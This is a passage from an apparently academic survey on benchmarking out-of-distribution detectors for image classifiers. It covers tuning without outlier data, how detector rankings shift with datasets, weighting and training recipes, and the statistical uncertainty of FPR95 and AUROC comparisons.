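Fitting on more outlier datasets reduced the problem but did not remove it. On ImageNet, the unsorted list inflated by 13.65 points with one other dataset to fit on and by 8.33 points with four. Inflation was still falling at four, the most the benchmark allows, so these data don't show how many datasets would be enough. The usual check is still the right one for some users. For example, a factory that knows which faulty images its camera produces can fit a detector to them and test it on more of the same.

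### Choosing constants without outliers

A user without any outliers can tune a score by leaving some of the known classes out of training. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, train new copies of the network, each without a random group of classes, and treat the missing classes as outliers. They look for the constants that best separate known from missing classes on average over the copies, then use them on the original network. They choose the number of missing classes in a similar way. Their search used 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each ImageNet-1K architecture.

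They compared tuning on left-out classes with tuning on noise images and on adversarial examples. Tuning on left-out classes gave PLF, which has seven constants, its best AUROC on 22 of 27 combinations of network and outlier set, and VRA its best on 17 of 27. For ReAct, ASH and KNN, which have one constant each, it was best in only 30 of 81 cases. Tuning a flexible score on noise can work very poorly. On CIFAR-100 with MNIST as the outliers, PLF had an AUROC of 51.75% after tuning on noise and 78.71% after tuning on left-out classes.

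The comparison with OpenOOD's validation outliers is more informative, because those are the usual alternative. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | Near-OOD, OpenOOD tuning | Near-OOD, left-out classes | Far-OOD, OpenOOD tuning | Far-OOD, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38% | 77.44% | 93.67% | 92.64% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 78.22% | 95.74% | 95.26% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 71.48% | 90.18% | 89.93% |
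| VRA | 77.75% | 75.29% | 94.89% | 91.85% |
| PLF | 76.82% | 78.08% | 95.27% | 91.90% |

Mondal and colleagues call the two ways of tuning generally comparable, but tuning on left-out classes gave slightly better results for four of the five scores on near-OOD data and worse results for all five on far-OOD data. The counts are the same on ImageNet-200. Left-out ImageNet classes are near outliers, while OpenOOD tunes on OpenImage-O, which is one of the far test sets. Each way of tuning seems to work better on the kind of outlier it uses, and the differences are largest for the scores with more constants.

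The method has other weaknesses. On ImageNet-200, its rule for choosing the number of missing classes selected 10 for ASH, KNN and PLF. Ten classes gave the lowest test average of the four sizes tried, though by less than a point, and tied with 20 for KNN. When Lee and Kang retrained on class subsets to choose their single constant, the result on CIFAR-100 was worse than VarRatio's, and the chosen value varied about tenfold between class splits.

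Scores can also be tuned without retraining or real outliers, by creating artificial outliers from the logits. Park and colleagues propose FOLD, a score based on how sharply the energy function curves around an image's features. It divides the feature vector by $\lVert h(x)\rVert^{\alpha}$, and $\alpha$ needs tuning because the best value is near 1 on CIFAR-10 but near 0.2 on ImageNet. The automatic version, AutoFold, takes a labelled ID image, say a zebra, and sets the zebra logit to minus infinity. The remaining logits then represent an image whose true class is missing. AutoFold picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the original images from their masked copies.

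The next table gives AUROC, averaged over all the outlier sets, for AutoFold and for values of $\alpha$ fixed separately for each ID dataset. Park and colleagues describe the validation protocol as strictly separated.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLD, fixed $\alpha$ | 92.46% | 81.94% | 88.65% | 85.74% |
| FOLD, automatic $\alpha$ | 92.46% | 79.76% | 88.37% | 84.38% |
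| FOLD with ReAct, fixed $\alpha$ | 92.30% | 82.22% | 89.07% | 88.04% |
| FOLD with ReAct, automatic $\alpha$ | 92.30% | 79.40% | 89.03% | 83.85% |
| ReAct alone | 89.31% | 80.52% | 88.13% | 87.15% |

Automatic tuning doesn't reduce performance on CIFAR-10 but reduces it by up to 4.2 points on ImageNet-1K. Over the four datasets, FOLD averages 87.20% with a fixed $\alpha$ and 86.24% with automatic tuning, compared with 86.28% for ReAct, so FOLD leads only with the fixed values. The masking used to make the artificial outliers may be responsible. It changes an image's logits but not its feature vector, so a masked copy has the same feature length as the original. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much feature length counts, but the artificial outliers contain no information about how the lengths of real outliers differ.

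Separating validation classes from test classes is a weaker safeguard than holding out a whole dataset. OpenOOD's validation images for CIFAR include none of the test classes, but they have the same source and resolution as the TinyImageNet test images, and a flexible fit could learn those properties. Lee and Kang did not separate the classes within a dataset, so their results don't show how much of the inflation that separation would remove.

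## How rankings change with the dataset pair, and how much is noise

A score whose constants were fixed in advance can still rank first on one dataset pair and last on another. Some of these reversals come from real differences between the datasets, but others are so small that a new sample of images or a retrained network could undo them. A table of averages doesn't show which is which.

### Sixteen dataset pairs

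*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 dataset pairs, using ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For each ID dataset, the outliers came from the other two and from CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (objects), TinyImageNet and LSUN. The study left out pairs with many shared classes, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes. It set the constants without any outliers, so ODIN used a temperature of 1,000 and no pixel shift, and Mahalanobis used a single layer. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three runs, for the ten pairs with a CIFAR dataset as ID.

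| ID dataset | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3% | 67.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.0% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
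| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.2% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.7% | 84.7% | 86.9% |

On the six pairs with SVHN as the ID dataset, all three scores were between 94.8% and 97.0%. Mahalanobis was best on 12 of all 16 pairs and ODIN on the other four. MSP beat Mahalanobis on two pairs and ODIN on two others. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better than the others.

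The 16 pairs are not independent tests, however. The six SVHN pairs use the same networks, and Mahalanobis leads ODIN on them by at most 0.8 points. Mahalanobis loses most clearly on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and against STL-10, but these two pairs are nearly the same test because the outlier sets have almost the same classes.

Counting wins can also lead to a different conclusion than averaging. ODIN beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but their mean AUROCs are almost equal, at 88.5% and 88.4%. ODIN's loss of 6.7 points on CelebA cancels most of its small gains elsewhere.

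Two further experiments by Tajwar and colleagues changed the order without changing the test images. In the first, they tuned the constants of ODIN and Mahalanobis on the test outliers. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, this raised ODIN from 81.2% to 96.2% and Mahalanobis from 88.1% to 94.3%, so ODIN moved ahead. In the second, they trained the networks on only 10% of the ID images. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training set but on only three with the smaller one.

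They attribute the fall to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. But the networks also became much worse classifiers, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79.3% to 37.4%, and this could hurt Mahalanobis in other ways. Their own related score, POD, needs no covariance matrix. It averages an image's squared distance to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest of these averages. POD beat Mahalanobis on four pairs with the full data and on ten with the smaller training set, which gives some support to the covariance explanation.

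### A distance score and a confidence score swap places

Tajwar and colleagues use two toy datasets to show how such reversals can arise. The datasets contain points on a plane instead of images, and a linear classifier separates the two ID classes perfectly in both. The confidence score is MSP. The distance score is minus the distance to the closest training point, which is KNN with $k=1$ and no rescaling.

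The groups of points all lie around the diagonal $x=y$, so a point's position along it, $t=(x+y)/2$, is enough to classify it. Suppose the classifier puts its boundary at $t=b$, and the difference between the two logits grows by one for each unit of $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{MSP}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|t-b|}}$$

MSP depends only on the distance from the boundary. A steeper slope would change its values but not the order of the points.

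In the first dataset, the ID classes are clusters around $(-10,-10)$ and $(-2,-2)$, and the outliers are a cluster around $(6.5,6.5)$. The boundary is halfway between the classes, at $t=-6$.

| Group | $t$ | Distance from boundary | MSP | Distance to closest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID class 1 | −10 | 4 | 98.2% | under 1 |
| ID class 2 | −2 | 4 | 98.2% | under 1 |
| Outliers | 6.5 | 12.5 | 99.9996% | about 12 |

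The outliers lie beyond class 2, far from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point. MSP therefore puts every pair in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100% because the outliers are far from all the training data.

The second dataset places the outliers between the classes, around $(0,0)$. Class 2 is a ring of 15 points around $(8,8)$. Class 1 is a ring of nine points around $(-5,-5)$, plus six stray points near $(-0.8,-0.8)$. The ID points are split evenly between training and testing. A boundary halfway between the closest members of the two classes lies at about $t=2.7$.

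| Group | $t$ | Distance from boundary | MSP | Distance to closest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, ring | −3.2 or lower | at least 5.9 | at least 99.7% | at least 1.7 |
| Class 1, stray points | about −0.8 | about 3.5 | 97.1% | a few tenths |
| Class 2, ring | 6.2 or higher | at least 3.5 | at least 97.1% | at least 1.0 |
| Outliers | about 0 | about 2.7 | 93.7% | about 1.1 |

The outliers are now the group closest to the boundary, so MSP gives them the lowest scores and reaches an AUROC of 100%. Tajwar and colleagues report an AUROC of 32.5% for the distance score. It is low because the outliers are close to the stray points of class 1. Many points on the rings are further from their neighbours than the outliers are from these stray points, so the distance score rates them as less familiar than the outliers.

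These examples show that neither of the two scores is always better, but they don't show that this holds for distance scores in general. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the distances to all training points of a class and took the smaller average, the AUROC on the second dataset rose from 32.5% to 100%. The same rule would be perfect on the first dataset, where the outliers are far from every training point. But on the real dataset pairs with the full training data, POD, which follows this rule, did worse than Mahalanobis in 12 of 16 comparisons.

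### Winners on the ImageNet outlier sets

Even on much stronger networks, the best detector changes with the outlier set. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L against 14 outlier sets, including Fi-ImageNet-1k, which comes from mislabelled ImageNet validation images. The table lists the best detector on each set by FPR95 and by AUROC. The last column gives the best detector by FPR95 on the small samples from which the NINCO team had removed familiar classes.

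| Outlier set | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | ViM | ViM | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ | NECO |
| 360OpenSet | Energy with ReAct | Mahalanobis++ | NECO |
| COOD | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ | GEN |
| ImageNet-O | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ |
| Textures | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ |
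| Places | NNGuide | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-easy | NECO | Mahalanobis++ | GEN |
| SSB-hard | ViM | ViM | Energy |
| Species | Mahalanobis | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | NAC | GEN | NAC |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | Mahalanobis++ | |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | NECO | |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis++ | |

Seven different detectors have the lowest FPR95 on at least one of the 14 full sets, and Mahalanobis++ has the lowest on six. On six sets, the detector with the highest AUROC is not the one with the lowest FPR95. The detector with the lowest FPR95 also changes between the full set and its cleaned sample in seven of 11 cases, but the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images, so chance may explain some of the changes.

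Knowing which detector ranked first tells you little about how close the others were. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, 13 of the 21 detectors have an FPR95 between 65.0% and 68.2%. Two of these, SCALE and relative Mahalanobis++, have very different AUROCs, 63.9% and 84.2%. They accept nearly the same share of outliers at the 95% threshold, but their results differ widely at other thresholds.

### The weight of each dataset

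The detector with the best average can also change when the datasets stay the same but their weights change. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested zero-shot detectors, which use a vision-language model such as CLIP without further training, on 17 ID datasets ranging from bird species to satellite photographs. With CLIP, each of the seven detectors they compared accepted more than 80% of outliers on at least one ID dataset.

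Their main average covers ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. It gives equal weight to the ImageNet pair, the CIFAR pair and MNIST, so MNIST alone counts for a third. They also report averages without MNIST. The table adds an average that weights all five datasets equally, calculated from their results for each dataset. The values are FPR95, so lower is better, and ranks among these six detectors are in brackets.

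| Detector | MNIST weight 1/3 | MNIST weight 1/5 | MNIST left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | 38.1% (1) | 39.4% (1) | 41.5% (1) |
| Mahalanobis | 40.0% (2) | 47.9% (5) | 59.8% (6) |
| Maximum logit | 40.2% (3) | 43.6% (2) | 48.6% (4) |
| MCM | 42.6% (4) | 45.0% (3) | 48.5% (3) |
| CSP | 48.6% (5) | 46.9% (4) | 44.5% (2) |
| NegLabel | 56.4% (6) | 53.9% (6) | 50.1% (5) |

GL-MCM adds a similar score, computed on image patches, to MCM. NegLabel and CSP also compare the image with thousands of WordNet words that are not ID class names. These words help on ImageNet, but CSP accepts 56.7% of the outliers for MNIST, compared with 30.8% for MCM. If the other four datasets have equal weight, CSP beats MCM when MNIST has less than about 13% of the total weight. Mahalanobis falls from second place to last place because it accepts 0.2% of the outliers for MNIST but 96.6% of those for ImageNet-1K.

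None of these weights is correct for every user. Someone deploying a detector on photographs has little reason to give handwritten digits a third of the weight. OpenOOD's equal weighting of the outlier sets within each group isn't correct for every user either, but readers can apply their own weights to the results for each dataset.

**Why the ID dataset matters.** De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals using two properties of CLIP's similarities between an image and the class names. The "level" is the highest similarity, and the "sharpness" is the highest similarity minus the average. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class names, and another has 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15. Both have the same sharpness, so MCM scores them equally. The maximum logit scores the first image higher because its level is higher.

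On ImageNet, a familiar photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, so sharpness is useful. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, almost all the useful information is in the level, and the maximum logit has an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. As in the toy datasets, each score ignores something that separates ID data from outliers on some datasets but not on others.

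Some of the variation may instead come from ID contamination. For 12 of the 17 ID datasets, De la Jara and colleagues took outliers from the sets made for ImageNet and did not remove classes that also occur in the new ID dataset.

The Complementary Evidence Guard combines an existing score with level and sharpness. It converts each of the three numbers into a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID images and uses the lowest percentile as the new score, so an image must look familiar in all three ways. On the five main datasets, it lowered the average FPR95 of MCM from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also shrank the gap between the best and worst of five detectors that use no outside words from 29.9 to 3.3 points, so the choice of original detector mattered much less.

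They designed the method on smaller versions of the same five tasks, so these gains may be overestimates. When they applied it to MCM with two other vision-language models, five of the ten results got worse. Independently of the method, they recommend reporting the worst result over ID datasets alongside the mean, and testing detectors again whenever the ID dataset or the model changes.

### The sampling error of FPR95

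Suppose a detector's threshold is fixed and it would accept a share $p$ of all outliers of some kind. A test set contains only $n$ of them. Count 1 for each accepted outlier and 0 for each rejected one. Each count has variance $p(1-p)$, and FPR95 is the average of the $n$ counts. If the images are independent, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

The bound on the standard error holds because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, which it reaches at $p=1/2$. The bound is 1.95 points for the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k and 0.65 points for the 5,879 images of NINCO. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result.

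Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger outlier sets. For the best detector on NINCO, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.36 points across subsets, and the formula predicts 1.38 after a correction for drawing from a limited pool. The 21 detectors ranked in nearly the same order on the subsets as on the full set, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.95. The best few can still change places when the overall correlation is this high, and Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that 655 images may not be enough to separate them.

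The formula covers only one source of error, the choice of outlier images. It leaves out at least three others.

The threshold is estimated from a sample of ID images, so it has its own error. With 9,000 ID images, the share of all ID images that the threshold would accept has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points around 95%. For detector A from the worked example with normal distributions, accepting one more point of ID images near the threshold means accepting about 3.6 more points of outliers. This adds an error of about 0.83 points to A's FPR95 of 36.1%. The formula gives only 0.51 points for 9,000 outliers, so it leaves out the larger part of the error.

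Detectors tend to accept or reject images of the same class together. NINCO has 64 classes with about 92 images each, and one detector accepted 98% of the fur seals. For estimating how a detector would do on other classes, 92 fur seals provide much less information than 92 unrelated images. With classes of equal size $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between images of the same class, the variance is larger by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$ than it would be for independent images. For an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, the standard error is 0.49 points if the images are independent. A correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, would raise it to about 2.1 points. The correction would hardly affect Fi-ImageNet-1k, which has 522 concepts in its 655 images, so this smaller dataset could then be about as precise as NINCO.

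Even when both sets of images are fixed, training the network again with a different random seed changes the result. This variation produced the ±3.92 points on MSP's near-OOD FPR95 in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark. More test images would not reduce it, and results from a single pretrained network don't show it.

### Comparing two scores on the same images

Two detectors with overlapping confidence intervals can still differ reliably. They score the same images, so an outlier that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and much of the sampling error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If $u$ outliers fool only the first detector and $v$ fool only the second, then at fixed thresholds

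$$\text{difference in FPR95}=\frac{u-v}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two detectors have FPR95 values of 67.6% and 65.0% on 655 outliers. The 2.6-point difference corresponds to 17 images. The two cases below would look identical in a published table.

| | Detectors mostly agree | Detectors make unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers that fool only the first | 27 | 155 |
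| Outliers that fool only the second | 10 | 138 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Difference divided by standard error | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The second detector is probably better on outliers like those in the left column. In the right column, the difference is no larger than one would expect from chance. An unpaired comparison would give a standard error of 2.6 points in both columns, too large to detect the difference in the left one.

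On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best two detectors on each network are too close for an unpaired test to separate. A paired test might find a real difference, but readers can't run one from the FPR95 values alone because it requires each detector's decision on each image.

Resampling lets the paired comparison also account for error in the threshold. One draws ID images and outliers at random with replacement, recomputes both detectors' thresholds and FPR95 on that draw, and records the difference in FPR95. The spread of the differences over thousands of draws shows how uncertain the comparison is. De la Jara and colleagues used 5,000 paired draws for each combination of 13 groups of ID data and three vision-language models. In 33 of the 39 combinations, the same detector won more than 95% of the draws. Most of these wins are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which images were tested, but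 the resampling doesn't account for the choice of outlier datasets.

Comparing 21 detectors with each other involves 210 pairs. If all the detectors were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about ten false positives. Picking the best detector on the test set also favours whichever one was lucky. Choosing it on half the images and measuring it on the other half would avoid this bias.

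### Random class splits

Researchers in open-set recognition, who split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, usually repeat the experiment with up to five random splits and report the average. CIFAR-10 allows 210 ways to choose six known classes, so five splits are a small sample.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much results depend on chance. They trained networks on the five class splits of MNIST from an earlier paper, using 100 random seeds for each split. MSP's AUROC differed between splits, but it also varied considerably within a single split when only the seed changed.

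They then tested five methods (MSP, MSP with a temperature, ODIN, OpenMax and Monte Carlo dropout) on several colour-image datasets, with 1,000 random splits for each. OpenMax adds an extra "other" class to the outputs, and Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs over repeated passes with random features switched off. To imitate a typical paper, they drew five of the 1,000 results for each method, averaged them and noted which method did best. They repeated this 10,000 times.

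Five splits are too few to rank the methods reliably, because the winner often changes when the experiment is repeated. ODIN was usually the most likely to win by AUROC, but MSP with a temperature and OpenMax also won often. For AUPR-Out on TinyImageNet, each of the five methods, including plain MSP, won more than 15% of the time, so a single five-split experiment could have ranked any of them first.

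Kirchheim and colleagues also asked how many splits it takes to show that two methods differ. For every pair of methods and every dataset, they increased the number of splits until the difference in mean AUROC was significant at the 5% level. Five or fewer splits were enough in only six cases, and for several combinations even 1,000 were not enough. A difference that is still not significant after 1,000 splits is probably too small to matter in practice.

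Their counts depend on the test they used. Welch's t-test treats the two methods' results as independent samples, so differences between easy and hard splits count as noise. Suppose AUROC varies between splits with a standard deviation of five points and one method is better by one point. An unpaired test then needs about 190 splits for each method. If both methods are run on the same network for each split, and the difference between their AUROCs has a standard deviation of only one point, a paired test needs about seven. Pairing could therefore make small experiments much more informative. But testing again after each added split raises the chance of a false positive, so some of the small counts may be too low.

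Kirchheim and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100's classes with 1,000 different seeds and measured MSP's AUROC against SVHN and two kinds of random noise. The AUROC again varied widely from seed to seed. It tended to be higher on SVHN than on the left-out CIFAR-100 classes, and lower on the noise. A method can therefore do worse on images that look nothing like the training data than on left-out classes from the same dataset.

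## How rankings change with the architecture and the training recipe

Changing the network can change how post-hoc scores rank, even when the test images stay the same. Each score relies on some regularity in a network's features or logits, and the training recipe affects whether the network has it. Researchers often test a new score on only one or two backbones, so a published ranking may depend as much on those backbones as on the scores.

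### Why a score depends on the recipe

ReAct is the clearest example of a method whose ranking changes with the architecture and training recipe. It caps feature values at a high percentile of the values seen on ID data, so its effect depends on the distribution of a network's feature values.

Suppose a network has 20 features and its top logit is their sum. A familiar image gives every feature a value of 1, so its logit is 20. An outlier gives one feature a value of 25 and the rest 0, so its logit is 25 and it looks more familiar than the familiar image. The 90th percentile of the in-distribution feature values is 1. Capping every feature at that value leaves the familiar image's logit at 20 and lowers the outlier's to 1.

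In network S, an ID image gives a value of 20 to one feature, which depends on its class, and 0 to the other 19. An outlier gives 8 to each of two features. The logits are 20 and 16, so the ID image correctly scores higher without a cap. ReAct doesn't help at any percentile, because 95% of the ID values are 0. A cap at the 90th percentile would be 0 and erase every feature, while a cap at the 99th would be 20 and change nothing.

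Real training recipes can push a network from V towards S. MixUp trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. The newer ResNet-50 weights in the torchvision library (TorchVision 2 below) were trained with both, plus label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging over training. Krumpl and colleagues compared these recipes with the standard one, using iNaturalist images as the outliers.

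| Training recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Each row of the table has a better classifier but worse detection than the row above it. The results come from OpenOOD's code, so FPR95 presumably treats outliers as the positive class.

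Much of ReAct's decline also occurs with the plain logits. ReAct still beats the maximum logit by 12 to 17 points on the first three networks, and does worse than it only on TorchVision 2. That network's features are also the most unusual. Compared with the standard network's features, they vary much less, the feature vectors are much shorter, and the share of values close to zero is more than a hundred times higher.

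Label smoothing probably explains part of the damage to the logits. With ordinary labels, the training loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. Label smoothing typically takes 10% of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct class has probability 0.9001 and each other class has 0.0001, so the correct logit leads the others by $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)\approx9.1$. Training therefore pulls familiar images towards the same moderate lead, and fewer of them have logits far above those of outliers.

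A change of architecture can also change how scores rank. The final features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, because they come from a layer that sets negative values to zero. The final features of a standard vision transformer come from a normalisation layer and can be positive or negative. A rule for capping or pruning feature values developed on a ResNet therefore acts on a different distribution in a transformer.

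### One architecture, 56 recipes

The four recipes in the table come from a larger study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, who ran 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. They kept the architecture and the ID dataset fixed so that differences between networks would come from training. One network is the standard ResNet-50, another kept its convolution filters at random values, and the other 54 fall into four groups. The mean AUROC in the table averages over all 21 scores and eight outlier sets.

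| Group | Networks | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.6% to 75.9% | about 71% to 88.9% |
| Augmentation of the training images | 22 | 60.2% to 78.6% | 79.7% to 89.7% |
| Contrastive or self-supervised training | 7 | 69.0% to 77.4% | 79.0% to 88.0% |
| Improved recipes for high accuracy | 10 | 77.5% to 80.9% | 74.3% to 86.7% |

Training on adversarial examples makes the network harder to fool, but strong versions reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

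The eight outlier sets fall into four categories: near and far (OpenOOD's sets for ImageNet-1K), extreme (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and synthetic (NINCO's unit-test images). Krumpl and colleagues tuned any hyperparameters in the scores separately for each network, on validation images that included outliers. The published constants mostly suit the standard recipe, so if they had been reused for the other networks, it would have been unclear whether a score failed because of its constants or because the score itself was unsuitable.

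Analysis of variance splits the variation in a set of results into shares that belong to each factor and to combinations of factors. Suppose score X has an AUROC of 95% on network P and 75% on network Q, while score Y has 85% on both. Both scores average 85%, so the choice of score explains none of the variation. Network P averages 90% and network Q 80%, which explains half of the squared deviations from the overall mean of 85%. The other half is the interaction between score and network. X does five points better on P than the network average and five points worse on Q, and Y does the reverse. When the interaction is large, the better score can depend on the network, as it does here.

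In the study, the factors were the network, the score and the category of outliers.

| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.22% |
| Network and score together | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| All three together | 8.66% |
| Score | 7.08% |
| Score and outlier category together | 5.30% |
| Network and outlier category together | 3.39% |
| Residual | 10.62% |

The choice of score alone accounts for 7% of the variation, and how well the score suits the network accounts for three times as much.

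Random variation contributes to these shares. With 56 networks and 21 scores, the interaction between network and score has $55\times20=1{,}100$ values that can vary freely. The residual comes from differences between outlier sets in the same category, such as SSB-hard and NINCO. Judging by the size of the residual, chance would account for about 2.5 of the interaction's 21.05 points, so most of the interaction is real. The three-way interaction has 3,300 free values, and chance would account for about 7.5 of its 8.66 points, so it adds little, although Krumpl and colleagues call it non-trivial.

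The shares of variation also depend on which outlier sets and networks the study included. Without the two near sets, the outlier category explains less than 7% of the variation, and the interaction between network and score rises to 33.4% (33.87% in a supplementary table). All the scores perform poorly on near outliers, which limits how much they can differ. Leaving out the far sets instead lowers the interaction to 16.5%. A study with fewer adversarially trained networks would presumably find different shares.

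AUROC often varied more across the 56 networks on extreme and synthetic outliers, which are supposedly easy to detect, than on near outliers. A score that detects unfamiliar animals consistently can therefore fail on handwritten digits when the training recipe changes.

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 scores on each of the 56 networks by average AUROC, with 1 as the best, and then averaged each score's ranks over the networks. If all the scores were equally good, each would have a mean rank of about 11. A Friedman test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the differences in mean rank were due to chance.

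SCALE, which rescales each image's features before computing the energy, has the best mean rank at 5.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM, which uses correlations at every layer, has a mean rank of 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The intervals overlap, so the study doesn't firmly establish which is better on average.

The paper ranks SCALE first, followed by NNGuide, ASH and fDBD, but its next sentence ranks GRAM second. Both can be true if the first ranking covers only scores that combine features with outputs, as those four do and GRAM does not. NNGuide weights the energy by an image's similarity to its nearest training images, and fDBD uses the distance from an image's features to the classifier's decision boundaries.

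If the intervals are the usual ones for a mean, their widths imply that SCALE's rank has a standard deviation of about 4.0 places across networks, and GRAM's about 2.6. SCALE often ranks near the top, but on some networks it ranks much lower.

Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between specialists and generalists. SCALE, ASH, ReAct, GradNorm and DICE (which keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most) do best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the network on which their developers probably tested them. GRAM and fDBD lose little when the recipe changes. GRAM's average AUROC across the networks is 1.74 points below its result on the standard network, and fDBD's is 2.17 points below. The usual explanation for GRAM's stability is that it does not depend on the absolute size of the last features, and that earlier layers keep information about simple outliers such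 as digits.

A mean rank doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, and it gives every recipe the same weight. Someone who will only use the standard ResNet-50 doesn't need to give up SCALE just because it fails on other networks.

### Accuracy as a guide

In earlier work, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks with higher accuracy on their known classes were better at recognising unknown ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, reported the same relation across many pretrained networks when MSP was the score. If this relation always held, users could pick the most accurate network and ignore its training recipe.

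On the 56 ResNet-50s, detection first improves with accuracy and then declines. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.19%, −0.082 above it, and 0.04 over the whole range. The pattern is similar in all four outlier categories and when FPR95 replaces AUROC. It also appears separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, so low scores on misclassified images don't fully explain it.

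Neither the rise nor the decline holds generally. The rise comes mostly from the adversarially trained networks, where the strongest adversarial training reduced both accuracy and detection. The decline is a very weak correlation, and its reported p-value is small mainly because the calculation covers thousands of results. Individual recipes matter much more than the trend. For example, two of the improved recipes from the timm library, A1 and A1h, produce networks with nearly equal accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15%, but their mean AUROCs are 84.65% and 75.69%.

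The trend also differs by score. As accuracy rises to the standard level, detection improves steeply with MSP and modestly with KNN. Above that level, detection declines clearly with SCALE and ReAct but hardly changes with GRAM and GEN (a score based on the entropy of the largest softmax probabilities).

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found a positive relation between classification accuracy and out-of-distribution detection because they compared different architectures using few detection scores. Larger networks tend to be better at both tasks, which produces a correlation even if higher accuracy doesn't cause better detection.

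Bitterwolf and colleagues found support for part of this account when they tested 11 detection methods on NINCO with networks of many architectures, some of them pretrained on larger datasets. With MSP, the average FPR95 fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose, much as the earlier studies would predict. With the best method for each network, this trend disappeared, and all the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K performed about equally well. Picking the best method on the test set makes every network look better, but that alone would not obviously remove a trend.

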